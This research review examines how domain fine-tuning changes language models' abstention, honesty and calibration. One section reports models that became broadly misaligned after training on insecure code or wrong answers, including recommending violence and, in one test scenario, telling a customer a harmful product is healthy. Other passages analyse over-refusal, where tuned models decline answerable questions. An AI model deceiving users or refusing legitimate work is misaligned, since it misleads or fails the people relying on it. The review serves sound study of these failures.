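Both tuned models scored much higher on questions that nobody can answer than on questions about invented things. But this table has no row for the model before tuning, so some of this gap may have been there from the start. A separate graph shows a large fall in the HotpotQA model's honesty on FalseQA during training.

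Medical training didn't do more damage than general training. The model tuned on HotpotQA, whose questions cover many subjects, had a lower average F1 than the medical model (52.0 against 57.2) and a smaller average gap (31.1 points against 34.6). If narrowness of subject were the main cause of the damage, the medical model should have done worse. The comparison isn't decisive, because the amount and format of the training data may differ.

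The medical model also did poorly in its own field, answering only 10.3% of MedMCQA's test questions correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the model may have had to write out its answers without seeing the options. Either way, its results may not carry over to medical models that do well in their own field.

Shi and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that fine-tuning harms honesty in law and medicine, including *Large Legal Fictions* and the medical hallucination study by Kim and colleagues. *Large Legal Fictions* tested only general models, and Kim and colleagues compared medical models with general models other than the ones they were fine-tuned from. Neither study isolates the effect of fine-tuning, so the main evidence for this harm is Shi and colleagues' own experiment.

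### Why refusing everything scores well

A model can score well on F1 by refusing every question. If half the questions are unanswerable, such a model has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of about 67%. If a share s of the questions is unanswerable, refusing everything gives an F1 of 2s/(1 + s). Readers therefore need to know what share of a test's questions is unanswerable before judging its F1 scores.

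The results of Rehearsal, a method that mixes some "I don't know" examples into the fine-tuning data, let us infer the share of unanswerable questions in each of these five tests. On FalseQA, the HotpotQA model trained this way had an F1 of 67.1 and a gap of only 2.3 points. The small gap means the model treated answerable and unanswerable questions almost identically, and with an F1 of 67.1 it must have been refusing nearly all of them. That score fits a test in which about half the questions are unanswerable, as do the scores on NEC, RefuNQ and KUQ. On SelfAware, Rehearsal's F1 was only 48.5, which suggests that about 31% of the questions are unanswerable and that refusing everything would score about 47.

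A model that refused everything would average an F1 of about 63 over the five tests. This is higher than either tuned model's average, even though the model would be useless.

When half the questions are unanswerable, F1 and the gap together determine both refusal rates. With F for F1 and g for the gap, both written as fractions:

refusal rate on unanswerable questions = F(1 − g) ÷ 2(1 − F)

Subtracting the gap from the refusal rate on unanswerable questions gives the refusal rate on answerable ones. On FalseQA, the model trained with Rehearsal refused about 99% of unanswerable questions and 97% of answerable ones. The model tuned on HotpotQA without Rehearsal refused about 50% and 26%, so its behaviour was much more useful despite its lower F1.

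*DeclineCraft* (2026) found the same problem in models fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its baseline model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy over all answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The baseline model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined. Trust-Align 3B was about as accurate as before on the questions it did attempt, so the training had made it refuse more often without making it much better at choosing what to refuse.

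### What the tuned model kept

If a model abstains less after fine-tuning, the tuning may have damaged its ability to recognise what it doesn't know (self-knowledge), or only its ability to say so (self-expression). Shi and colleagues argue that only self-expression suffers, based on two experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tuned on HotpotQA.

First, Shi and colleagues trained the tuned model to say "I don't know" where appropriate. They built the training data with an established method that samples a model's answers to find what it doesn't know and changes the target replies accordingly. Honesty on FalseQA rebounded after only 60 training steps (updates to the weights). They reason that a model that had lost the underlying information would need longer to relearn it.

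However, a model can learn to refuse indiscriminately in a few steps. In the main results for this kind of training, F1 on FalseQA rose from 56.5 to 68.6, but the gap fell slightly, from 23.3 points to 20.9. By the formula above, refusals rose from about 50% to 86% of the unanswerable questions and from about 26% to 65% of the answerable ones. The speed of the rebound is weak evidence because much of the rebound could be a general shift towards refusing.

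In the second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a FalseQA question is answerable. Probes trained on the tuned model had a high AUROC at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the tuned model without retraining. If fine-tuning had erased or scrambled the signal, the probes from the original model should have failed. They found the same pattern when they updated all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

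The probes are better evidence than the quick rebound, but they show only that the tuned model can still represent questions with true and false premises differently. False premises often involve odd combinations of words, which a probe might detect without any information about what the model knows. The probes' success at every layer, including the earliest, is compatible with this explanation.

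These questions also have no answer, whereas a medical model asked about an obscure rule of contract law is given a question that has an answer the model may not know. A signal that detects false premises may not detect such gaps in knowledge, which matter most when a specialised model is asked about another field.

### Repairing the tuned model

Since the signal seemed intact, Shi and colleagues tried to restore its expression without retraining the model. Their method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), resets some of the weights to the values they had before fine-tuning. It needs 128 examples that test honesty and 128 from the domain task.

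It begins by measuring how much each neuron, here one row of a weight matrix, matters for honesty and for the task. The measure is the average squared gradient, which is large if small changes to the neuron's weights would strongly affect performance. Each neuron then gets a priority:

priority = honesty importance × log(honesty importance ÷ task importance)

A neuron with an honesty importance of 4 and a task importance of 1 has a priority of about 5.5, using natural logarithms. If its task importance were also 4, its priority would be zero. The method selects the top half of the neurons in each weight matrix and keeps only the 40% of matrices in which fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most, relative to their original size. It resets the selected neurons in those matrices, which hold about 20% of the model's parameters.

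Fine-tuning adjusted all the weights together, so the reset weights no longer fit the tuned weights around them. HCNR therefore adds a correction to the reset weights that brings each layer's output on the honesty examples as close as possible to the original model's output.

Both the choice of neurons and the correction contribute to the method's results. For the medical model, full HCNR reached an average F1 of 73.0 and an average gap of 46.2 points. These fell to 65.7 and 41.8 without the correction, and to 67.4 and 40.4 with the correction but randomly chosen neurons. With random neurons and no correction, the scores were close to those of the unrepaired model. Accuracy on MedMCQA barely changed, at 10.33% against 10.30%. The repair took under four minutes on one graphics processor, less than half as long as the fastest retraining alternative.

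In the main results, HCNR raised average F1 by 40% for the HotpotQA model and 28% for the medical one, relative to the tuned models' scores. The abstract reports that HCNR "recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty", but this figure may be an average of such gains across experiments rather than the share of lost honesty that was restored. If so, it does not show how close the repaired models came to the originals.

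Part of the gain in F1 also comes from refusing more often. The table gives approximate refusal rates for the medical model, calculated from its published F1 scores and gaps. It leaves out SelfAware because that test has a different balance.

| Test | Tuned: unanswerable / answerable | Rehearsal: unanswerable / answerable | HCNR: unanswerable / answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% / 22% | 99% / 96% | 84% / 59% |
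| NEC | 33% / 12% | 100% / 97% | 74% / 34% |
| RefuNQ | 39% / 9% | 92% / 80% | 72% / 31% |
| KUQ | 54% / 6% | 99% / 87% | 85% / 20% |

On every test except FalseQA, HCNR widens the tuned model's gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, so its effect is far from blanket refusal. But it also makes the model decline many more answerable questions. On FalseQA, the repaired model refuses more than half of the answerable questions, and the gap shrinks from 28.6 points to 25.7.

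A wider gap doesn't prove better discrimination either, because a model can widen it by refusing at a lower level of doubt. A standard model from signal detection theory can separate the two effects. It assumes the doubt signal follows one bell curve for answerable questions and another of equal width for unanswerable ones. On FalseQA and RefuNQ, the medical model's refusal rates before and after repair are almost exactly what the same signal would produce at two different thresholds. After repair, the signal separates answerable from unanswerable questions slightly better on KUQ and clearly better on NEC.

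This supports Shi and colleagues' main claim in one respect. If the repair works mostly by moving the threshold, the information was already in the model before the repair. Users of the repaired model would also have to accept more needless refusals in return for fewer invented answers.

### An older explanation

An earlier explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model represent inputs from different sources more similarly. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, studied RoBERTa, a small model of the same type as BERT. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's confidence in its guesses at hidden words was fairly well calibrated on text from several sources, with an ECE between about 0.03 and 0.08 when the usual proportion of words was hidden.

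He and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They tested it on more Quora questions, on pairs of tweets, and on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with the task. ECE was 0.024 on the Quora questions and 0.101 on the tweets. On the Wikipedia text, where confidence should have been low, average confidence rose to nearly 100% after three passes through the training data.

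Fine-tuning may have left the model with less basis for lowering its confidence on unfamiliar text. In plots of the model's internal activity, text from the three sources formed distinct groups before fine-tuning, but the groups were much harder to tell apart afterwards. To test this explanation, He and colleagues continued training the model to guess hidden words in its pre-training text while it learned the new task. The ECE on tweets fell to 0.013, and accuracy stayed almost the same.

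LoRA, which preserves the original model by freezing its weights, worked less well, reducing the ECE on tweets only to 0.086. The damage also varied by task. When He and colleagues trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, ECE was 0.022 on familiar data and 0.041 on unfamiliar data. On a commonsense task, ECE rose from 0.014 on familiar data to 0.088 on unfamiliar data, while accuracy fell from 84% to 43%.

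This result is compatible with the probe experiment, since a model can stop representing the difference between Quora and Twitter while still representing the difference between true and false premises. But RoBERTa learned its classification task from scratch during fine-tuning, so there is no earlier confidence on the same task to compare with. A chatbot can already answer or decline medical and legal questions before a developer fine-tunes it. He and colleagues' account is a plausible hypothesis about chatbots, but the direct evidence for it comes only from a much older kind of model.

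### Tests on more recent models

Some evidence from larger models supports this. *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA and tested it on data that differed from its training set, such as Yelp reviews after training on Amazon reviews. On the new data, the model became overconfident on answers with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. Rescaling its confidence could correct this, but only with a separate adjustment for each new kind of data. A developer can make that adjustment for a known second field, but not for whatever users might ask.

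Yelp and Amazon reviews are much more alike than medicine and law are. The test shows that even a modest change of source can worsen calibration, but not how calibration error grows with distance from the training data.

The damage may also depend on when a developer stops training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models for ten passes through the data and measured the quality of several confidence scores after each pass. On a measure of how well confidence identifies the answers to reject, quality could fall by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. Quality also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Comparing one tuned model with one original therefore provides only a small sample, even if the test has thousands of questions.

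Training a model to abstain in one domain doesn't always improve its abstention in others. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about dates and periods, then tested them on reading comprehension, commonsense and general knowledge. After supervised training on the easier questions, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters correctly abstained more often on the other tests. After supervised training on the harder questions, only the larger model did. Reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also found that a form of reinforcement learning reduced abstention.

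No published study seems to have given a medical model legal questions and compared its confidence with that of its parent model. The nearest result comes from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), in which training models to state their confidence better in other subjects also improved their stated confidence on legal and medical questions. Ordinary medical tuning, however, aims only to improve answers.

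Such a study would also have to account for changes in accuracy, because medical tuning might make a model forget some of what it knew about law. It would also need a control model tuned on many fields, to separate the effect of narrow training from the effect of further training in general.

### Training on false answers

Fine-tuning can also make a model dishonest on subjects far from the training data, but the known cases involve false or harmful answers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as recommending violence, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent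 misalignment. The tuned models also did markedly worse than control models on TruthfulQA, a test of how often a model repeats common falsehoods.

The control experiments are the most relevant to ordinary domain tuning. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the intent implied by the answers. Giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user implies an assistant that harms people, but correctly answering a medical exam question does not.

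*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on honesty more directly. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers in several fields. One of their tests, MASK, compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. In one scenario, a model acting as a seller's assistant tells a customer that a product is healthy, despite having information that the product may contain harmful substances. The table gives honesty scores for the part of MASK that asks models to provide facts, where higher is better.

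| Model | Before tuning | Correct finance | Subtly wrong finance | Correct law | Subtly wrong law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 21.2 | 52.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 64.2 | 24.1 | 65.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.1 | 39.1 | 20.8 | 39.1 | 8.4 |

Fine-tuning on correct finance and law answers slightly raised honesty in all three models, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong answers lowered it sharply. Medical answers had a similar effect on another test, which measures how often a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning. Llama's deception rate was 26.9% before tuning, 22.2% after tuning on correct medical answers and 34.5% after tuning on severely wrong ones. Training on wrong answers also made models less likely to admit that they couldn't answer an unanswerable question, which is the closest measure to abstention in Hu and colleagues' study.

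Training on correct data sometimes lowered scores. After training on correct code, Qwen2.5-7B's score for providing facts fell from 58.8 to 43.1. Its score on the statistics part of MASK fell from 50.0 to between 9 and 15 after training on correct code, mathematics or medicine. Llama's score on the same part fell from 70.8 to 29.2 after training on 10,000 general instructions, so such a drop can also follow training on broad data. Some scores rose after training on wrong data, including Qwen2.5-7B's score on the disinformation part, which went from 44.1 to 98.4 after training on severely wrong medical answers. No single part of MASK is therefore a reliable guide to honesty in general.

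Lying under pressure is also a different fault from poor calibration. A model could give the same answer under every kind of pressure, and so score well on MASK, while being 95% confident in answers that are right only half the time. The results for correct data therefore don't show that ordinary medical or legal tuning preserves calibration.

The practical concern is that a domain dataset may contain some bad answers. Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into the 10,000 general instructions. Llama's score for providing facts was 62.8 with no wrong answers, 50.4 when 1% of the data was wrong answers, and 43.1 at 2%. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge exam was essentially unchanged even at 5%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

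Those wrong answers came from a dataset built to cause misalignment, whereas the errors in a real medical dataset are more likely to be outdated advice or honest mistakes. Betley and colleagues cite one study that used incorrect answers written by people. That study also found broad misalignment, but its misaligned models tended to be incoherent, which would make the fault easier to notice.

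## How does fine-tuning make a model overconfident?

Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident by lowering its accuracy without lowering its confidence, or by raising only its confidence. Training data with facts that are new to the model can make it forget older ones, which lowers accuracy. When the training data repeat what the model already knows, there is little left to improve except confidence, which then rises above accuracy. Several groups have shown the loss of accuracy, but most didn't measure confidence.

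Both effects also occur outside specialist training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than their base models, whatever chat format the prompt uses. An instruction-tuned model may therefore already be overconfident before a developer fine-tunes it for medicine or law.

### Learning facts that are new to the model

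Researchers had long suspected that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a general model from Google. They first had to find out which facts it already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its likeliest answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

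- highly known: the likeliest answer was always right
- maybe known: the likeliest answer was sometimes right
- weakly known: the likeliest answer was never right, but a random sample sometimes was
- unknown: every attempt was wrong

They fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy was lower the more of them there were. A straight line fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

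test accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the fractions of the dataset made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured fall was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

These averages include many questions that the model could never answer. The damage was much larger among highly known facts. After training on unknown facts alone, the model's accuracy on the highly known facts was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% at the end. Some of the harm also spread to kinds of question absent from the training data, so learning where places are could make the model worse at naming who founded something.

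In another test, Gekhman and colleagues kept the unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". After 50 passes, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 34% of all the questions right and 21% wrong, compared with 39% and 61% after ordinary training. This shows that the harm came from training the model to produce answers to the unknown questions, not from the questions themselves.

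### Forgetting, and how to prevent it

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. In the first pass or two through the training data, the model learned the question format and answered up to 93% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them all. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so fine-tuning as such did not cause the loss. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the loss was 11 to 12 points.

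This work counts a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model used to get the question right. It does not measure stated confidence. If confidence fell along with accuracy, the model would still be well calibrated, so the fall in accuracy is only half of an explanation for overconfidence.

Kaplan and colleagues then looked for ways to avoid the loss, such as updating only some of the model's weights. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store many of the model's facts. The table shows the results of training each kind of layer alone and of two other methods.

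| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, no unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. That suits a developer who wants to teach a format or style, but not one who wants to add medical knowledge. The paper is also inconsistent about how far this result extends. Its table for the small model shows that training the whole attention block is safe, but according to an appendix on the larger models, only updating a single part of that block gave the same protection.

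Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts and keep most of the old ones. The developer first trains the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and saves a frozen copy called the teacher. Training then continues on all the data with this loss:

loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

distillation loss = average over tokens of τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

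The task loss is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, and it drives the learning of new facts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model in training (the student) have moved from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives Italy 80% and Greece 20%. KL is zero if the student gives the same probabilities and 0.83 if it swaps them. The weight λ, set to 1 here, controls how heavily the loss penalises such shifts. The temperature τ divides the raw scores of both models before they become probabilities. It was set to 0.5, which makes the most likely tokens dominate the comparison. The factor τ² offsets the temperature's effect on the size of the updates.

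With this loss, accuracy on old facts ended only about 2 points below its peak. Comparing only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as comparing the whole vocabulary, while comparing 76 random tokens had no effect. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less. The method seems to work because it preserves the model's ranking of plausible answers. It might also preserve the model's uncertainty, since the teacher's probabilities on unknown facts come from before the model learned them, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test calibration.

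The problem was smaller with more ordinary data. When the model was trained on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training and 1.7 points with self-distillation. Because accuracy had first risen, the model ended standard training only 2.6 points below its starting level, a difference of about six questions on a 229-question test.

### Three explanations for the forgetting

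Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is copied behaviour, in which the model may learn to answer whether or not it has the knowledge, because fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts push out old ones because the model has run out of room. The third is interference, in which learning a fact about one name changes what the model produces for similar names.

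To test whether the model was copying a habit of answering or running out of room to store facts, researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were copying a habit, both kinds should do similar harm, and if it were running out of room, the harm should depend on the number of facts. Instead, a million facts about places with name-like labels reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about places with random identifiers reduced it by no more than 4.

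Labels that mixed the two gave intermediate results. The table shows the loss after 10,000 new facts and how similar the model's internal representations of the labels were to those of real cities before training.

| Label | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces randomised | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece randomised | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
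| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence for interference. Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a model of memory in which learning a new fact changes an old one in proportion to the overlap between the two names. Forgetting then depends on the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap between their names and the old one. A fact is harder to forget if it had a wide margin over the alternatives before the new facts were learned.

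The model of memory is only qualitative, as the paper acknowledges. Squaring the identifiers' similarity of 0.45 and multiplying by their number, one million, gives about 200,000. The same calculation for the 10,000 name-like labels can't give more than 10,000, even at perfect similarity. By this measure the identifiers should have done more harm than the name-like labels, but they did less. The similarity scores rank the two kinds of label correctly but don't measure the overlap that causes the harm.

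The test also doesn't rule out a weaker version of the copying explanation, in which a model learns to guess whenever it sees a string like "Loc_fcfb46ee" but not when it sees an ordinary name. And because the model could originally answer all the test questions, the results can't show whether it became more likely to guess when it had no answer, which is the behaviour that matters most for abstention.

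### Confidence about unfamiliar people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, directly measured confidence on unfamiliar names. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and a university, and tested them on people who were not in the training data. As with unknown birthdays, a model with no information about someone should use the overall frequencies. With 100 equally common universities, that means giving each one 1%, for a baseline average loss of 4.6 (loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer). A model that gave 50% to one university at random would have an average loss of about 5.2. A loss above the baseline is therefore a sign of overconfidence.

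The models' loss on unfamiliar people rose above this baseline as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals. Until then, their predictions had been close to the overall frequencies. Even after they became overconfident, they were less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, so their confidence could still help identify invented answers. The overconfidence appeared during the first phase of training, so it can arise without fine-tuning.

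When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the data helped accuracy recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared rarely in the original data caused no such collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that strengthening half-learned facts is safer than adding new ones when specialising a model.

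Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of facts matters as well as the amount. They also used invented people, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of them before fine-tuning, leaving the others unknown to it. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute, such as the university, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. When unknown people replaced only some of the examples, accuracy declined gradually at first. But when the researchers removed the remaining known examples of that attribute, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy.

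The errors spread mainly through shared wording. Training a model on a reasoning task about unknown people lowered accuracy by 25.6 points on the same task, 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Ending the training with known facts, amounting to 20% of the data, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on known facts alone.

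The two groups disagree about what changes inside the model. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the person's name as it learned new facts, and that holding the output of its attention layers steady reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed, and they reproduced the forgetting in a small network with no attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues' result fits the second account better, because training the feed-forward layers alone caused the full loss. But changing feed-forward layers can also alter what later attention layers do, so the drop in attention to names may result from the same damage.

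### Repeating what the model already knows

Fine-tuning on facts the model already knows protects accuracy in all these experiments, but it can worsen calibration. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted multiple-choice science questions by whether Llama-3-8B already knew the answers. They then fine-tuned the model on six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known. ECE rose with the share of known questions, and was already higher with one known question in five than with none. They found the same trend in three other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and on MedMCQA, the medical question set from the previous section.

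The training loss helps to explain this overconfidence. On a question the model already gets right, the only way to reduce the loss is to raise the probability of the right answer. Raising it from 80% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.01. This extra confidence can carry over to new questions, including those the model gets wrong. In training on known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas in training on unknown questions both rose together.

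Training on known questions also made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to which of its answers were right. On questions from other datasets, its confidence averaged above 85% on both right and wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.77 after 600 steps, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. Rescaling its confidence afterwards could therefore correct only part of the problem.

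Removing known questions from the data is not a reliable cure. Deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on one science dataset and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead keep them and limit how much confidence the model can gain from them. Their method, CogCalib, has three steps:

1. A short initial phase of training teaches the model the format and style of the answers. Without it, an unfamiliar style can make a known answer look unknown.
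2. The software classes each example as known if the model's loss on the correct answer is below a threshold. It resets the threshold as training goes on, by checking which value best separates right from wrong answers on a small separate set.
3. Unknown examples get the ordinary loss. Known examples get an added penalty for excessive confidence.

One such penalty, label smoothing, lowers the target probability for the right answer. With four options and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the target is 92.5% instead of 100%, so training does not reward a higher probability. The second penalises only large gaps between the options' scores, and the third rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. Known and unknown examples are separated because applying a penalty to the unknown ones as well reduced accuracy.

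On five multiple-choice datasets, CogCalib reduced Llama-3-8B's ECE by an average of 65% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with little change in accuracy. On the science questions, for example, ECE fell from 0.112 to between 0.025 and 0.073, depending on the penalty. When the same model answered psychology questions, ECE fell from 0.234 to between 0.095 and 0.148.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on MedMCQA and tested it in other fields. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE). Temperature scaling adjusts the model's confidence after training, and here they chose its setting using medical questions. The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a general-knowledge dataset.

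| Test | MedMCQA, ordinary | MedMCQA, temperature scaling | MedMCQA, CogCalib (three versions) | HotpotQA, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.165 | 0.368 | 0.079–0.094 | 0.200 |
| Law | 0.226 | 0.342 | 0.141–0.170 | 0.288 |
| Economics | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.053–0.078 | 0.184 |
| Physics | 0.181 | 0.348 | 0.098–0.134 | 0.229 |
| Science (OpenBookQA) | 0.080 | 0.548 | 0.031–0.053 | 0.127 |
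| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.069 | 0.586 | 0.024–0.029 | 0.159 |

CogCalib improved calibration on every test, though its expected calibration error (ECE) on law was still poor, at 0.14 or more. Temperature scaling made calibration far worse, with an ECE of 0.586 on ARC-Challenge. The model answered 74% of that test's questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.26 of the error, and the rest must be underconfidence. The model was trained on open-ended MedMCQA questions but tested on multiple-choice ones, so the change of format may have harmed calibration more than the change of subject.

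The medical version was better calibrated than the HotpotQA version on all six tests. As with abstention in the previous section, training on a single subject did no more harm than training on many. The comparison isn't strict, because the HotpotQA set was larger and the two versions differed in accuracy. The table also has no figures for the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much calibration error either dataset added.

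### How the two effects fit together

Unknown facts increase errors in one set of experiments and improve calibration in the other. Both findings can hold because accuracy and calibration are different measures. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and 80% confidence. If learning new facts makes it forget old ones, its accuracy might fall to 65% while its confidence stays at 80%. If it is instead trained on facts it already knows, its confidence might rise to 95% while its accuracy stays at 80%. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points in both cases. Lowering the model's confidence would close either gap, but it wouldn't restore the correct answers lost in the first case.

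The length of training probably matters too. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did little harm until the model had trained on them many times, while Wang and colleagues tracked confidence over a few hundred steps. The kind of question may also matter. Learning where one town is doesn't help a model locate another, but practice on hard science questions may improve its answers to similar ones, so its accuracy could rise along with its confidence. None of the experiments discussed here measures both confidence and forgetting while a model learns isolated facts over many passes, so the worst case, in which confidence rises as accuracy falls, remains a prediction.

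Filtering out facts that are new to the model, or adding facts it has already learned, protects its existing knowledge but can make it more overconfident. As general models learn more in pretraining, more of any medical or legal dataset will repeat what they have learned, so overconfidence from repetition should become the more common of the two problems. Repetition could explain why UltraMedical seemed to contain much the same information as the general model but weighted it badly, though nobody appears to have sorted its training data by what Llama had already learned.

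These results suggest that the most harmful domain data is likely to include new facts about names that resemble familiar ones. Many drug names share endings, so teaching a model about a new antibody could disturb what it produces for older ones, although the experiments used places and invented people, not drugs. A dataset that introduces a whole category of new facts, such as the doses of recently approved drugs, should do more harm if it includes no familiar examples of that category. Half-known facts are the most vulnerable to damage. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell 21 points on maybe-known facts and 13 on highly known ones, and much of a general model's specialist knowledge is probably half-known. Training over many passes on exam questions that the model already answers correctly should increase overconfidence the most.

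Direct evidence from medicine is limited. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained three general models to describe medical terms, using either Wikipedia text or the models' own statements, after a probe of each model's internal activity had removed those that looked false. Wikipedia was more accurate but gave worse results. After training on Wikipedia, 57% of Mistral's claims were supported, compared with 69% after training on its own statements. The shares were 44% and 61% for Gemma, and 49% and 65% for Llama 2. No model trained on Wikipedia did worse than before training, when the shares were 35% for Mistral, 44% for Gemma and 33% for Llama 2. Part of the improvement may come from length, since Mistral's descriptions shrank from about 66 claims to nine, and shorter texts tend to contain a smaller share of errors.

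In practice, a dataset mixes new facts with familiar ones, and the net effect is hard to predict. *Confident in a Confidence Score* compared confidence before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure. Confidence became worse at ranking answers by quality in 112 combinations and better in 104, and the model's state before fine-tuning did not predict the direction of the change. Scores based on token probabilities tended towards overconfidence, while scores based on agreement between samples tended towards underconfidence.

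## Are general models honest about uncertainty because they are broad?

Training breadth doesn't seem to make a model honest about uncertainty. Leading general models all train on a wide range of subjects, yet they differ greatly in how often they guess, and developers have changed that rate sharply from one version to the next. Post-training seems to explain more of these differences than model size does. But no published study seems to have varied breadth alone, so breadth may still have a smaller effect.

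### Does size explain it?

The idea that large general models can recognise the limits of their knowledge owes much to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested base models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then judged whether its answer was true. The researchers used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. According to the summary in *AbstentionBench*, this confidence became better calibrated as the models grew, provided they were given the right prompt.

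This is evidence about size, but it is easy to mistake for evidence about breadth because the largest models are usually also the ones people call general. Models in one family normally learn from much the same mixture of text, so they differ in number of parameters but not in the range of subjects they were trained on.

Tests of post-trained models mostly find no benefit from size. *AbstentionBench*, built by researchers at Meta, mixes answerable questions with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. Some of these have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A reply counts as an abstention if it declines, asks for the missing detail or points out the problem. The main score is recall, which measures how often the model abstains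 when it should.

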